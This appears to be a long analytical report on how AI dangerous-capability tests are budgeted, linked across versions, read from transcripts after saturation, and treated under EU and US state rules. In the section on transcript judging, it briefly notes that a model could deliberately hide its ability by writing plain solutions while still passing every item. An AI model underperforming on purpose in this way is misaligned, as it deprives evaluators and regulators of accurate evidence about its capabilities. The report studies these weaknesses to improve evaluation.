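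Evaluators had limited token budgets because older models soon stopped making progress, and extra tokens mostly added expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this assumption began to fail for models released from November 2025. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, which an attacker with very little money could afford. A score at 2.5 million tokens is therefore a poor basis for ruling out danger, even if it works well for comparing models.

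The token limit also distorts comparisons between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, and for models from the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget would therefore double about every three months at the large one. Keeping the budget fixed for comparability hid a growing part of what newer models could do.

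AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. In its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

Extra computing power helps much less in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five that did not concern hacking, budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores rose substantially on hacking, mathematics and some software tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The paper recommends reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing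 generations of models at matching points.

An evaluator can follow this advice and keep the old series by running a model once with 50 million tokens, recording when each success came, and counting every success after 2.5 million tokens as a failure. This recovers the score for the old limit. AISI calculates its horizons at different budgets in much this way. The recovered score may differ a little from that of a real run at the old limit, since a model that knows its budget may plan its work differently. The larger expense is rerunning the older models at the high budget, which is necessary for a fair trend at that budget.

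AISI also tests models on two network ranges, simulated corporate networks where a model must complete a long series of steps. The separate hacking tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and the ranges also test planning and persistence. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

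Counting steps makes this range useful even when no model finishes it. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and finished the range in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished it in six of ten, and also completed the other range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance, so the result on the other range is better evidence of improvement.

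AISI leaves the ranges out of its time-horizon estimate because two are too few to fit a curve to. Leaving them out also avoids another change to the tasks in the old series. AISI has kept using one range, "The Last Ones", unchanged, so new results can be compared with earlier ones. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished it once in ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. But the ranges are deliberately vulnerable, and the model starts with access to the network, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could attack a defended company. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences.

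### Linking tests through shared tasks

METR and AISI can add tasks to their suites because human time provides a common scale. Most dangerous-capability tests have no such scale, and their scores are percentages of whatever questions they contain. Item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to link school tests, can put different sets of questions on one scale without timing anyone. It estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model from the same table of passes and failures. The usual formula is

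p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. With a = 1, its chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

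METR's formula has the same form as the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR fixes the difficulties in advance, while item response theory infers them from the models' results. GPT-5's uneven record on tasks of similar length is a reason to infer difficulty from results. METR mentions a possible refinement in which a task's difficulty for models can differ from human time, but it had not explored this thoroughly by March.

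Suppose an old test has three tasks, and a new test keeps them and adds three more. Model A took only the old test, model B took all six tasks, and model C took only the three added tasks. The numbers are invented, and a is 1 for every task.

| | Shared 1 | Shared 2 | Shared 3 | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | Average score | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 50% | 27% | – | – | – | 50% | 1 |
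| Model B | 88% | 73% | 50% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 50% | 2 |
| Model C | – | – | – | 73% | 50% | 27% | 50% | 3 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |

The three models differ in ability, although each averages 50%. The calculation starts by setting the difficulty of the first shared task to 0. Model A's 73% on that task puts its ability at 1, and its other two scores put the difficulties of the remaining shared tasks at 1 and 2. Model B's higher scores on all three shared tasks put its ability at 2, and its scores on the new tasks put their difficulties at 2, 3 and 4. Given those difficulties, model C's scores put its ability at 3.

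Model C is therefore two units above model A, although they had no task in common. Model C would be expected to score 95%, 88% and 73% on the shared tasks. Model B is the only link between models A and C, and the quality of that link depends on the shared tasks.

Now suppose the three shared tasks are very easy, each with a difficulty of −4. Model A should pass them 99.3% of the time and model B 99.8%. In ten attempts at each task, both models will probably pass every time. The results would be much the same whether model B were equal to model A or five units better. The new tasks still show that model C is one unit above model B, but model C's lead over model A could be one unit or six.

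More attempts on these easy tasks would help only in theory. A tester would need about 2,000 attempts from each model to separate the two reliably on one such task, compared with about 35 on a task that model A passes half the time and model B passes 73% of the time. Models also sometimes fail very easy tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, as Opus 4.6 did in METR's suite. If that happened once in 200 attempts, it would outweigh the whole difference between the models. Shared tasks that both models always fail are equally useless for comparing them.

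A developer therefore has to link the old test to the new one before the old test is saturated, while some of its tasks still give mixed results for both older and newer models. If it is too late for that, the developer can look for an older model that still fails some of the old tasks and passes some of the new ones. It could also try to get more information from the old attempts, for example by predicting a model's ability from their transcripts.

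The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If the shared tasks come from those, the link will make the newer model look weaker than it is. The two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test had a similar problem on a small scale, since one model's score went up and the other's went down.

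### An index that is refitted each time

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Anthropic's version of it use this kind of statistical model, so they can include benchmarks that only some AI models have taken. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the scale needs a fixed point, and Anthropic sets one model at 130. It refits the whole scale each time, so past models' values shift slightly.

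In the example with three models, if further runs on the shared tasks lowered model B's ability from 2 to 1.8, the estimated difficulties of the new tasks would fall by 0.2. Model C's ability would fall by the same amount, although nobody had tested it again. METR's method avoids this because it fits each model separately, so adding a new model never changes an older model's horizon. But METR needs a human completion time for every task, while Anthropic can add any benchmark that enough models have taken.

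A reader who compares one model's index value from an old system card with another's from a new card is mixing two scales. Anthropic could prevent this by publishing refitted values for all earlier models whenever it reports a new model, which would take no extra runs. The changes from refitting would matter more if a company defined a safety threshold in index points, because recalculation alone could move a model near the threshold across it.

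The index is already important evidence about the speed of AI progress. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's finding that the index values of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders probably have to give this figure more weight than METR did.

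The figure compares growth in two periods, so it is sound only if a point on the index means the same at the top of the scale as further down. That depends on benchmarks that are neither too hard for the older models nor too easy for the newer ones. Epoch AI, which found an acceleration in its own index and three other measures, says the shortage of such benchmarks is the limiting factor in its analysis. It also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR could test how much the 1.9 depends on a few benchmarks by leaving out one benchmark at a time, as AISI did with the models in its hacking trend.

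## An experiment on reading more from a saturated test

The shortage of suitable benchmarks limits Epoch AI's analysis, but it would matter less if evaluators could still learn something from tests that every strong model passes. Each attempt at a test leaves a transcript of what the model wrote, how it reasoned and which tools it used. If one model finds the cause of a bug at once and another fixes the same bug after twenty wrong guesses, the transcripts show the difference even though both models score a "pass".

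*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (Hamada, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder problems. The study came out of the LASR Labs research fellowship in October 2026 and has a co-author from AISI. It is the strongest evidence so far that an old test can keep some value after its scores no longer distinguish between models.

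### Recreating a saturated test

An evaluator with a saturated test usually can't check such a prediction, because the harder test needed doesn't exist yet. Hamada and colleagues avoided this problem by using old results. They sorted models released from 2023 to early 2026 into half-year periods, with eight models in each, and used the models from one period (the reference models) to make predictions about those from the next (the targets). The main results cover 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026, including versions of Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen. All 16 have downloadable weights and visible reasoning.

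The study covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The science and mathematics tests used exam and competition questions. The coding test had 258 tasks that a model carries out on a computer, including 50 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and the cybersecurity test had 117 hacking puzzles.

In each area, the researchers used item response theory to put all the models on one scale of ability. They counted an item as saturated if the three most able reference models all solved it on the first attempt, and as unsaturated otherwise. They drew up to 100 saturated items, spread evenly from easy to hard, and gave the prediction methods only the correct solutions to them. The methods had to predict each target's ability as measured on the unsaturated items alone.

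Since every solution was correct, scores could not separate the targets. The baseline therefore guesses that each target is exactly as able as the average reference model. The researchers compared it with four methods:

- In pairwise judging, a language model reads two correct solutions to the same problem and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model.
- In absolute scoring, a language model reads one solution and rates its author's capability from 1 to 10.
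- The deterministic features are simple counts, such as the length of the transcript, the number of tool calls and the frequency of hedging phrases.
- An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's content.

The researchers used reference models of known ability to work out how each method's output relates to ability. The judge was one of the three most capable reference models, so it was older than the models it judged.

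For pairwise judging, the researchers first had the judge compare the reference models with each other. This gave them the judge's sensitivity k, which measures how strongly its choices respond to a difference in ability. They then estimated a target's ability from its comparisons with each reference model:

estimated ability = reference model's ability + ln((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)) / k

Suppose k is 0.8 and the target wins 75 of 100 comparisons against a reference model with an ability of 1. The logarithm of 76/26 is 1.07, and dividing by 0.8 gives 1.34, so the target's estimated ability is about 2.3. The final estimate averages over all reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge was more reliable.

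### How well the methods predicted

The table shows the mean squared error of each method, so lower is better.

| Subject area | Baseline | Pairwise judging | Absolute scoring | Deterministic features | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 1.37 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
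| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.29 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error by a factor of about 5.3. Its estimates were typically off by about half a unit of ability (√0.26 ≈ 0.51), compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, an estimate half a unit too high would put that chance at 62%.

Across all areas, the three methods other than pairwise judging did not significantly beat the baseline on the researchers' main test, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Embeddings and absolute scoring significantly reduced the squared error, but only by about a quarter. Pairwise judging was also the only method that did not get worse as targets moved further beyond the strongest reference model, the situation a developer faces with a new frontier model.

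The factor of 5.3 makes the method look better than it is, because the baseline is easy to beat. The baseline assumes that new models equal the old average, but new models are usually better, so its guess is nearly always too low. As a rough check, the published ability estimates show that the average model gained 1.2 units in coding between early and late 2025. Assuming the same gain again would have cut the baseline's squared error for the early 2026 models about eightfold, compared with about fifteenfold for pairwise judging. The comparison is loose, because these estimates use all the items and not just the hard ones, but a trend line would have achieved much of the improvement without anyone reading a transcript. The main reason to analyze transcripts is therefore to detect when a model departs from the trend.

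A second analysis, which allows for differences between subject areas, also gives a more modest figure, with pairwise judging leaving 42% of the baseline's error (95% interval 20% to 93%). The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity and uncertain in science and mathematics.

### Which parts of a transcript mattered

Hamada and colleagues cut the transcripts into thirds and gave the judge one third at a time. The judge beat the baseline with any third in coding, but only with the final third in cybersecurity. The type of content mattered more than its position, and most of the signal was in the models' reasoning and tool calls.

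One physics question shows what the judge was responding to. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled a standard result and gave the right answer in a few lines. The stronger model, GLM-5.2, derived the result step by step, and the judge correctly picked its solution whichever came first. But the derivation gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2, and the judge missed this mistake both times. Absolute scoring gave both solutions 6 out of 10.

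The judge therefore rewarded solutions for including a derivation, whether or not it was sound. This is a weakness for safety purposes because a developer could unintentionally make its model look less capable by training it to answer briefly, and a model could deliberately hide its ability by writing plain solutions while still passing every item.

Transcripts of long computer tasks contain more to compare than answers to exam questions do. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Prediction in the other direction failed. For example, mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability with an error of 2.52, worse than the baseline. The researchers can't yet tell whether this difference comes from the tasks' length and tool use or from their subject. If length and tool use explain it, the method should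 work better on hacking exercises and research tasks than on OpenAI's written biology questions, which resemble the science items.

### Where the predictions failed

The results for earlier periods are much more mixed. Coding and cybersecurity have results only for the last two periods, and pairwise judging clearly beat the baseline in both. The table compares the two methods in the other two areas.

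| Targets released | Science, baseline | Science, pairwise | Mathematics, baseline | Mathematics, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when developers released the first open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Pairwise judging had an error of 0.24 on the three older-style targets and 6.20 on the five reasoning models, whose measured ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. An evaluator relying on these predictions would have expected a reasoning model to succeed only 5% to 11% of the time on a task it had an even chance of solving.

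Both the judge and the reference models came from late 2024, before the change. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was probably only part of the problem. The method's calibration could not have revealed the problem, because it measures reliability on the reference models. The deterministic features had a much larger error, 578, probably because the new transcripts were much longer than any in the reference set.

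Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about a capability only for the kind of system it was validated on. The early 2025 result is a clear example. Pairwise judging handled models that were better than its references but failed on models that worked differently, and a developer may not know in advance which kind it has built. The two areas where the method does best have no targets from early 2025, so nobody knows whether it would have failed there too.

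In science, predictions were also worse with older reference models. The error for early 2026 targets was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. In mathematics, predictions for early 2026 targets got worse as the researchers added items, which suggests that the judge had a consistent bias that extra comparisons reinforced.

### How far the results carry over

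Weaker models could still fail some of the items the experiment counted as saturated. When the researchers kept only the items that all 16 reference and target models of a period had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. It was only 19% in coding but reached 118% in science, which is worse than guessing the old average. A developer whose models all pass an old question set is closer to this stricter case than to the main results.

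Closed models are harder to judge because their developers usually hide the reasoning, which contains much of the useful information. The researchers tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with the reasoning hidden for all models. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, by varying amounts, and no other method did significantly better than the baseline. The result is encouraging for outside evaluators, but the test covered only coding, where the method is strongest. Developers can read their own models' full reasoning, so they could probably predict better than outsiders.

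The measured ability used as the right answer is itself an estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that human tests tend to have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI evaluations have many more items and far fewer models. Hamada and colleagues had 23 models in their main coding data. Some items may also be faulty, since 50 of the coding tasks come from the benchmark that OpenAI abandoned.

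### Keeping transcripts and rerunning old tests

Even with these limits, the study is a good reason to save the transcripts of every dangerous-capability test, including the reasoning, and to run old tests on new models for the transcripts as well as the score. Pairwise judging needs transcripts from recent models, which a developer can't recreate after withdrawing a model. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, describes item-level records as expensive to collect and often the bottleneck for this kind of analysis. The judging itself cost only $55 to $105 per half-year period, and in coding and cybersecurity about $6 was enough to beat the baseline.

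Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which AI agents reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. After the best agents approached full marks, transcripts revealed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. Transcripts and usage records also showed differences between agents with the same score. Two agents scored 97.4% on the corrected test, but one cost about 60% less to run. For a dangerous capability, a lower cost could let more people carry out an attack.

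Reading transcripts can also correct scores that are too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that models solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. On a dangerous-capability test, an error of that size could support a false conclusion that a model lacks the capability.

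Kirgis and colleagues also answer the objection that a language model reading transcripts is as fallible as the test it is meant to check. They argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than extra runs. The argument is convincing for finding faults, because a person can confirm each one, but less so for estimating ability. In the physics example, the judge reached the right verdict for a poor reason, and nobody could have known without the measured abilities.

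Developers should therefore use pairwise judging as an early warning, where an estimate well above the trend would justify more expert testing. They should not use a low estimate to rule out danger, because the method's largest failure was an underestimate of a new kind of model. A developer could first check the method on its own past models, although a good record up to late 2024 would not have revealed the problem that followed.

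Getting more information from a saturated test would not make it the right test if it was built for the wrong threat. Hamada and colleagues predicted ability on harder items from the same benchmarks. Applied to Anthropic's older virology tests, their method could at best show how a model would do on harder questions about known pathogens, not whether it could help experts design a novel weapon.

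## What laws and outside auditors ask of a developer's tests

In the cases so far, developers decided which tests to keep. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now also influence that decision through rules for companies that build the most capable AI models. None of these rules prescribes a particular dangerous-capability test, unlike car-emissions law, which specifies the test. The EU requires developers to use current methods, which discourages them from keeping old tests. The three state laws mainly require developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, so a developer may have to keep an old test if its framework names it.

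*The GPAI Code of Practice*, from the think tank interface, describes the problem that regulators were trying to solve. Specific rules for a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before they take effect, and vague ones leave companies unsure what they have to do. A regulator can avoid writing obsolete rules by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods or by holding a company to its own framework, but either way someone else has to decide which tests are good enough.

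### The EU's duty to use current methods

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code on dangerous capabilities, and it covers the most advanced models on the EU market. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

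Signatories must carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" before putting a model on the market. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what developers accept as best at the time. A developer therefore can't defend an old test just by saying that its competitors still use it.

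The same standard applies to elicitation. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. A signatory could still publish hacking scores at the small token budget that AISI uses for comparability, but it would probably break the Code if it based its safety decision on those scores alone, because attackers can use many more tokens.

The Code also requires tests to have external validity, which means that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Anthropic's persuasion test is weak on this point because Claude models played the people the campaign was meant to influence. Tests must also be reproducible, meaning that other researchers can repeat a given result with the same data, code and conditions. This doesn't require a developer to give the next model the same test. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility without publishing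 the questions by giving the test securely to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

The Code allows old tests in two places. One is a recital that permits a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This would suit a small model that fails an easy test. But in the invented example at the start, a model that failed a saturated test still had a 4.8% chance of being above the threshold, and a regulator might not accept that as conclusive.

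The Code leaves more room for older tests between full assessments. Signatories must then run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training, and these don't have to meet the full standard. The Code gives automated tests as an example. OpenAI's biology question sets would fit here because they take little time to run and can reveal a sudden change.

The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for preparing, running and analysing most tests, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to reuse existing ones. But the Code also requires that testers have the engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. A developer that relies on an old test therefore has to maintain it, which Anthropic had partly stopped doing with its AI research tasks.

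### Recording a change under the Code

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include new doubts about the external validity of the tests and major improvements in testing methods. Another company's work can therefore oblige a developer to reassess a model it already sells. For its most capable models, a signatory must usually update the report at least every six months, even without such a reason.

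OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified cast doubt on Claude Opus 4.6's score, which was just below Anthropic's threshold. This duty probably would not have required an update, because Anthropic was not relying on that score to avoid any security requirements. If Anthropic had been relying on it, the audit would have been a clear reason to reopen the assessment.

Each update to a Model Report must include a version number, the date and a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. Signatories must do the same when they update their safety frameworks. This is the most explicit rule on recording changes in any of the four texts, but it doesn't cover a test dropped between one model and the next, because the new model gets a new report rather than an update. Anthropic dropped its AI research tasks in this way between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.1. The AI Office can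 ask a developer to justify its choice of methods, but the public has no such right.

The Code has stronger rules on keeping records. A signatory must keep a detailed description of its tests and their results for at least ten years after releasing the model. The Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five would be far too few for the pairwise judging that Hamada and colleagues tested, so a developer that wants to use that method later has to save more.

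### An exemption that depends on comparable scores

One part of the Code does reward comparability. If a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model, a signatory can skip some of the work, such as bringing in independent evaluators or publishing a summary of its Model Report. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on current benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

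This comparison works only if the developer ran both models on the same version of each benchmark. Anthropic's two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test show what could go wrong. Suppose a developer wanted to use Claude Mythos 5 as the reference model for Claude Opus 5.

| Scores compared | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Does Opus 5 score no higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the legacy version | 0.59 | 0.56 | No |
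| Both on the updated version | 0.55 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Opus 5 on the updated version, Mythos 5 on the legacy one | 0.55 | 0.56 | Yes |

The third comparison is meaningless because it mixes versions, but a developer that had never rerun Mythos 5 would have no other way to use its new Opus 5 score. Even the first two comparisons give conflicting results. The Code sets no number for a negligible margin, so a developer could argue that 0.03 qualifies. But the Code does require a wide safety margin for measurement errors, and for a test this noisy, that requirement should rule out the exemption or at least make repeated runs necessary.

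A saturated benchmark would make the exemption too easy to get, since two models that both score 99% look equally capable. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this. Together, the two requirements push developers towards linking, because a developer that adopts a harder benchmark has to run the old reference model on it before claiming the exemption. A developer that deletes its older models or stops maintaining the software that runs them can no longer do this.

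### The state laws and a developer's own framework

The EU Code also requires signatories to follow their own frameworks and to check, at least once a year, whether they have done so and whether the frameworks are still adequate. California's law puts more weight on whether developers have followed their frameworks.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them and uses outside assessors, and what would lead it to update the framework. When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments and their results.

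SB 53 does not prescribe a testing method or require a comparison with earlier models. The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define "material".

How easily a company can drop an old test therefore depends on how detailed its framework is. For example, one company might promise to run the Virology Capabilities Test and treat any model that scores below the expert average of 0.221 as safe, while another promises only to run suitable tests of virology knowledge. When every new model scores above 0.221, the first company has to keep running the test or amend its framework and explain why. The second can switch tests without amending its framework.

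The first company has little extra work to do, since a short justification would be enough. But a precise promise is easier for a regulator to enforce, so a company's lawyers are likely to prefer vaguer wording. SB 53 is therefore more likely to discourage detailed commitments than to keep obsolete tests in use. Outsiders would lose useful information, because a detailed framework lets them see which score would change the company's decision.

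SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. A company that cited a low score from a test it knew to be broken might violate this rule, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Publishing the score with a warning, as Anthropic did with its DNA screening test, would be much safer.

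New York's RAISE Act is close to California's SB 53. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original act on condition that the legislature bring it more in line with California's law. The amendment that gave the act its present form, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dates from January 2026. The version published by the New York State Senate repeats one of SB 53's statements of purpose almost word for word. Both laws require developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

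The two laws may diverge later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If that power extends to testing methods, the office could specify a test and replace it without waiting for the legislature.

### Annual audits in Illinois

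Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large developers, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires these developers to publish a framework and, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), to update it every year. California had considered requiring audits too. The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier draft, describes annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

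The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI. They also assess the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for making sure it does what it is supposed to do. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks. The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations.

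An audit of this kind could encourage a developer to keep an old test, because it is much easier to check whether the developer ran a test named in its framework than whether that test still measures anything useful. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the standard as whether the developer has "substantially complied", so skipping one test out of twenty might not matter. But a cautious developer could still decide that running an obsolete test is easier than explaining its absence to an auditor.

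The assessment of internal controls could have the opposite effect. An auditor could ask who approved a change to a test, when, and whether they had already seen the new model's results. Anthropic would have good answers about its screening test because it had warned about the grader in earlier system cards. OpenAI might have to explain why its virology set shrank between July and September 2026, and an auditor could ask for scores on the remaining questions. This kind of check discourages unrecorded changes to a test but not open ones.

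The law also makes missing tests easier to notice. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must publish summaries of their assessments in a machine-readable format. Anyone could then compare one model's summary with the next and see which tests had disappeared, as long as the developer kept the same test names.

The table compares what a developer would face in three situations. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts and summaries, since regulators and auditors have not yet settled how they will apply them.

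| What the developer does | EU Code | California's SB 53 | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies only on an outdated test named in its framework | Probably a breach, unless the test conclusively rules out the risk | Allowed, if the developer does not mislead anyone about the risk | Probably a finding of compliance |
| Stops running a test named in its framework | Has to update the framework and record the reason | Has to publish the new framework with a justification, if the change is material | A finding against the developer, if it did not change the framework first |
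| Replaces a test that its framework does not name | Has to describe the new test in the next Model Report | Has to summarise the new results | Probably no finding |

A company that operates in all these places has to meet the strictest requirement in each row, so the EU's duty to use current methods should override the incentive to keep an obsolete test. Following the strictest requirement doesn't help with the last row, because none of the three requires a developer to explain publicly why it broke a series of scores.

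### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators. This is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that predates these laws. The compliance framework sets capability tiers for each type of risk, such as harmful manipulation.

The framework fixes the tier definitions but not the tests, so Anthropic can replace its inconclusive manipulation test with a more realistic one without redefining Tier 2. This is sensible, because a description of the danger should stay valid for longer than any test of it. However, the framework does not require Anthropic to keep an old test or guarantee that scores for successive models will be comparable.

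Keeping its own policy separate from its compliance framework lets Anthropic revise the policy more freely. If the legal duties apply only to the framework, Anthropic can make changes such as its 2026 redefinition of the threshold for automated AI research without giving California a justification within 30 days.

A regulator could challenge that reading. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the scaling policy fits that description too. The question will matter more when the Illinois audits begin, because an auditor who examined only the compliance framework might never look at the tests that Anthropic runs solely under its scaling policy.

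### Stable and adaptable criteria for auditors

The Illinois law leaves auditors to work out how to audit an AI developer well. The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines an audit more broadly than a compliance check. With access to non-public information, auditors would verify a company's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practices.

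There are good reasons to keep some parts of an audit the same. If every audit follows a standard process and report structure, readers can compare companies. Standard contract terms make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Procedures that other people can reproduce and software can run are easier to apply consistently.

But Brundage and colleagues don't want the tests to be fixed. They argue that auditors should choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the company's, and should be able to change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. A company that knows which test it will face can prepare for it without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind changes in the industry.

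Brundage and colleagues' solution is mostly to standardise the process and leave the methods open. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and look at the whole organisation, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

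Readers can compare these levels even when the tests change. If a developer receives a second-level audit two years running, readers know that the auditors had similar access and relied on the company's word to a similar extent, even if they used different tests. But the levels don't show whether the newer model is more capable, so they can't replace a series of test scores.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A finding that relied on the Virology Capabilities Test could state that it holds only while the model scores below the expert average with the best elicitation available. A finding that ruled out dangerous hacking ability based on tests with a small token budget could lapse when someone shows that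 a larger, affordable budget lets models solve many more tasks.

With such conditions attached, an old test could remain in use for comparison while everyone knew that it no longer supported a claim of safety. The conditions would also have kept Anthropic's warning about LAB-Bench from disappearing from one report to the next. The main difficulty is that somebody has to notice when an assumption fails. AISI discovered the effect of larger budgets only because it paid for runs well beyond its usual limit.

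### What a report should disclose

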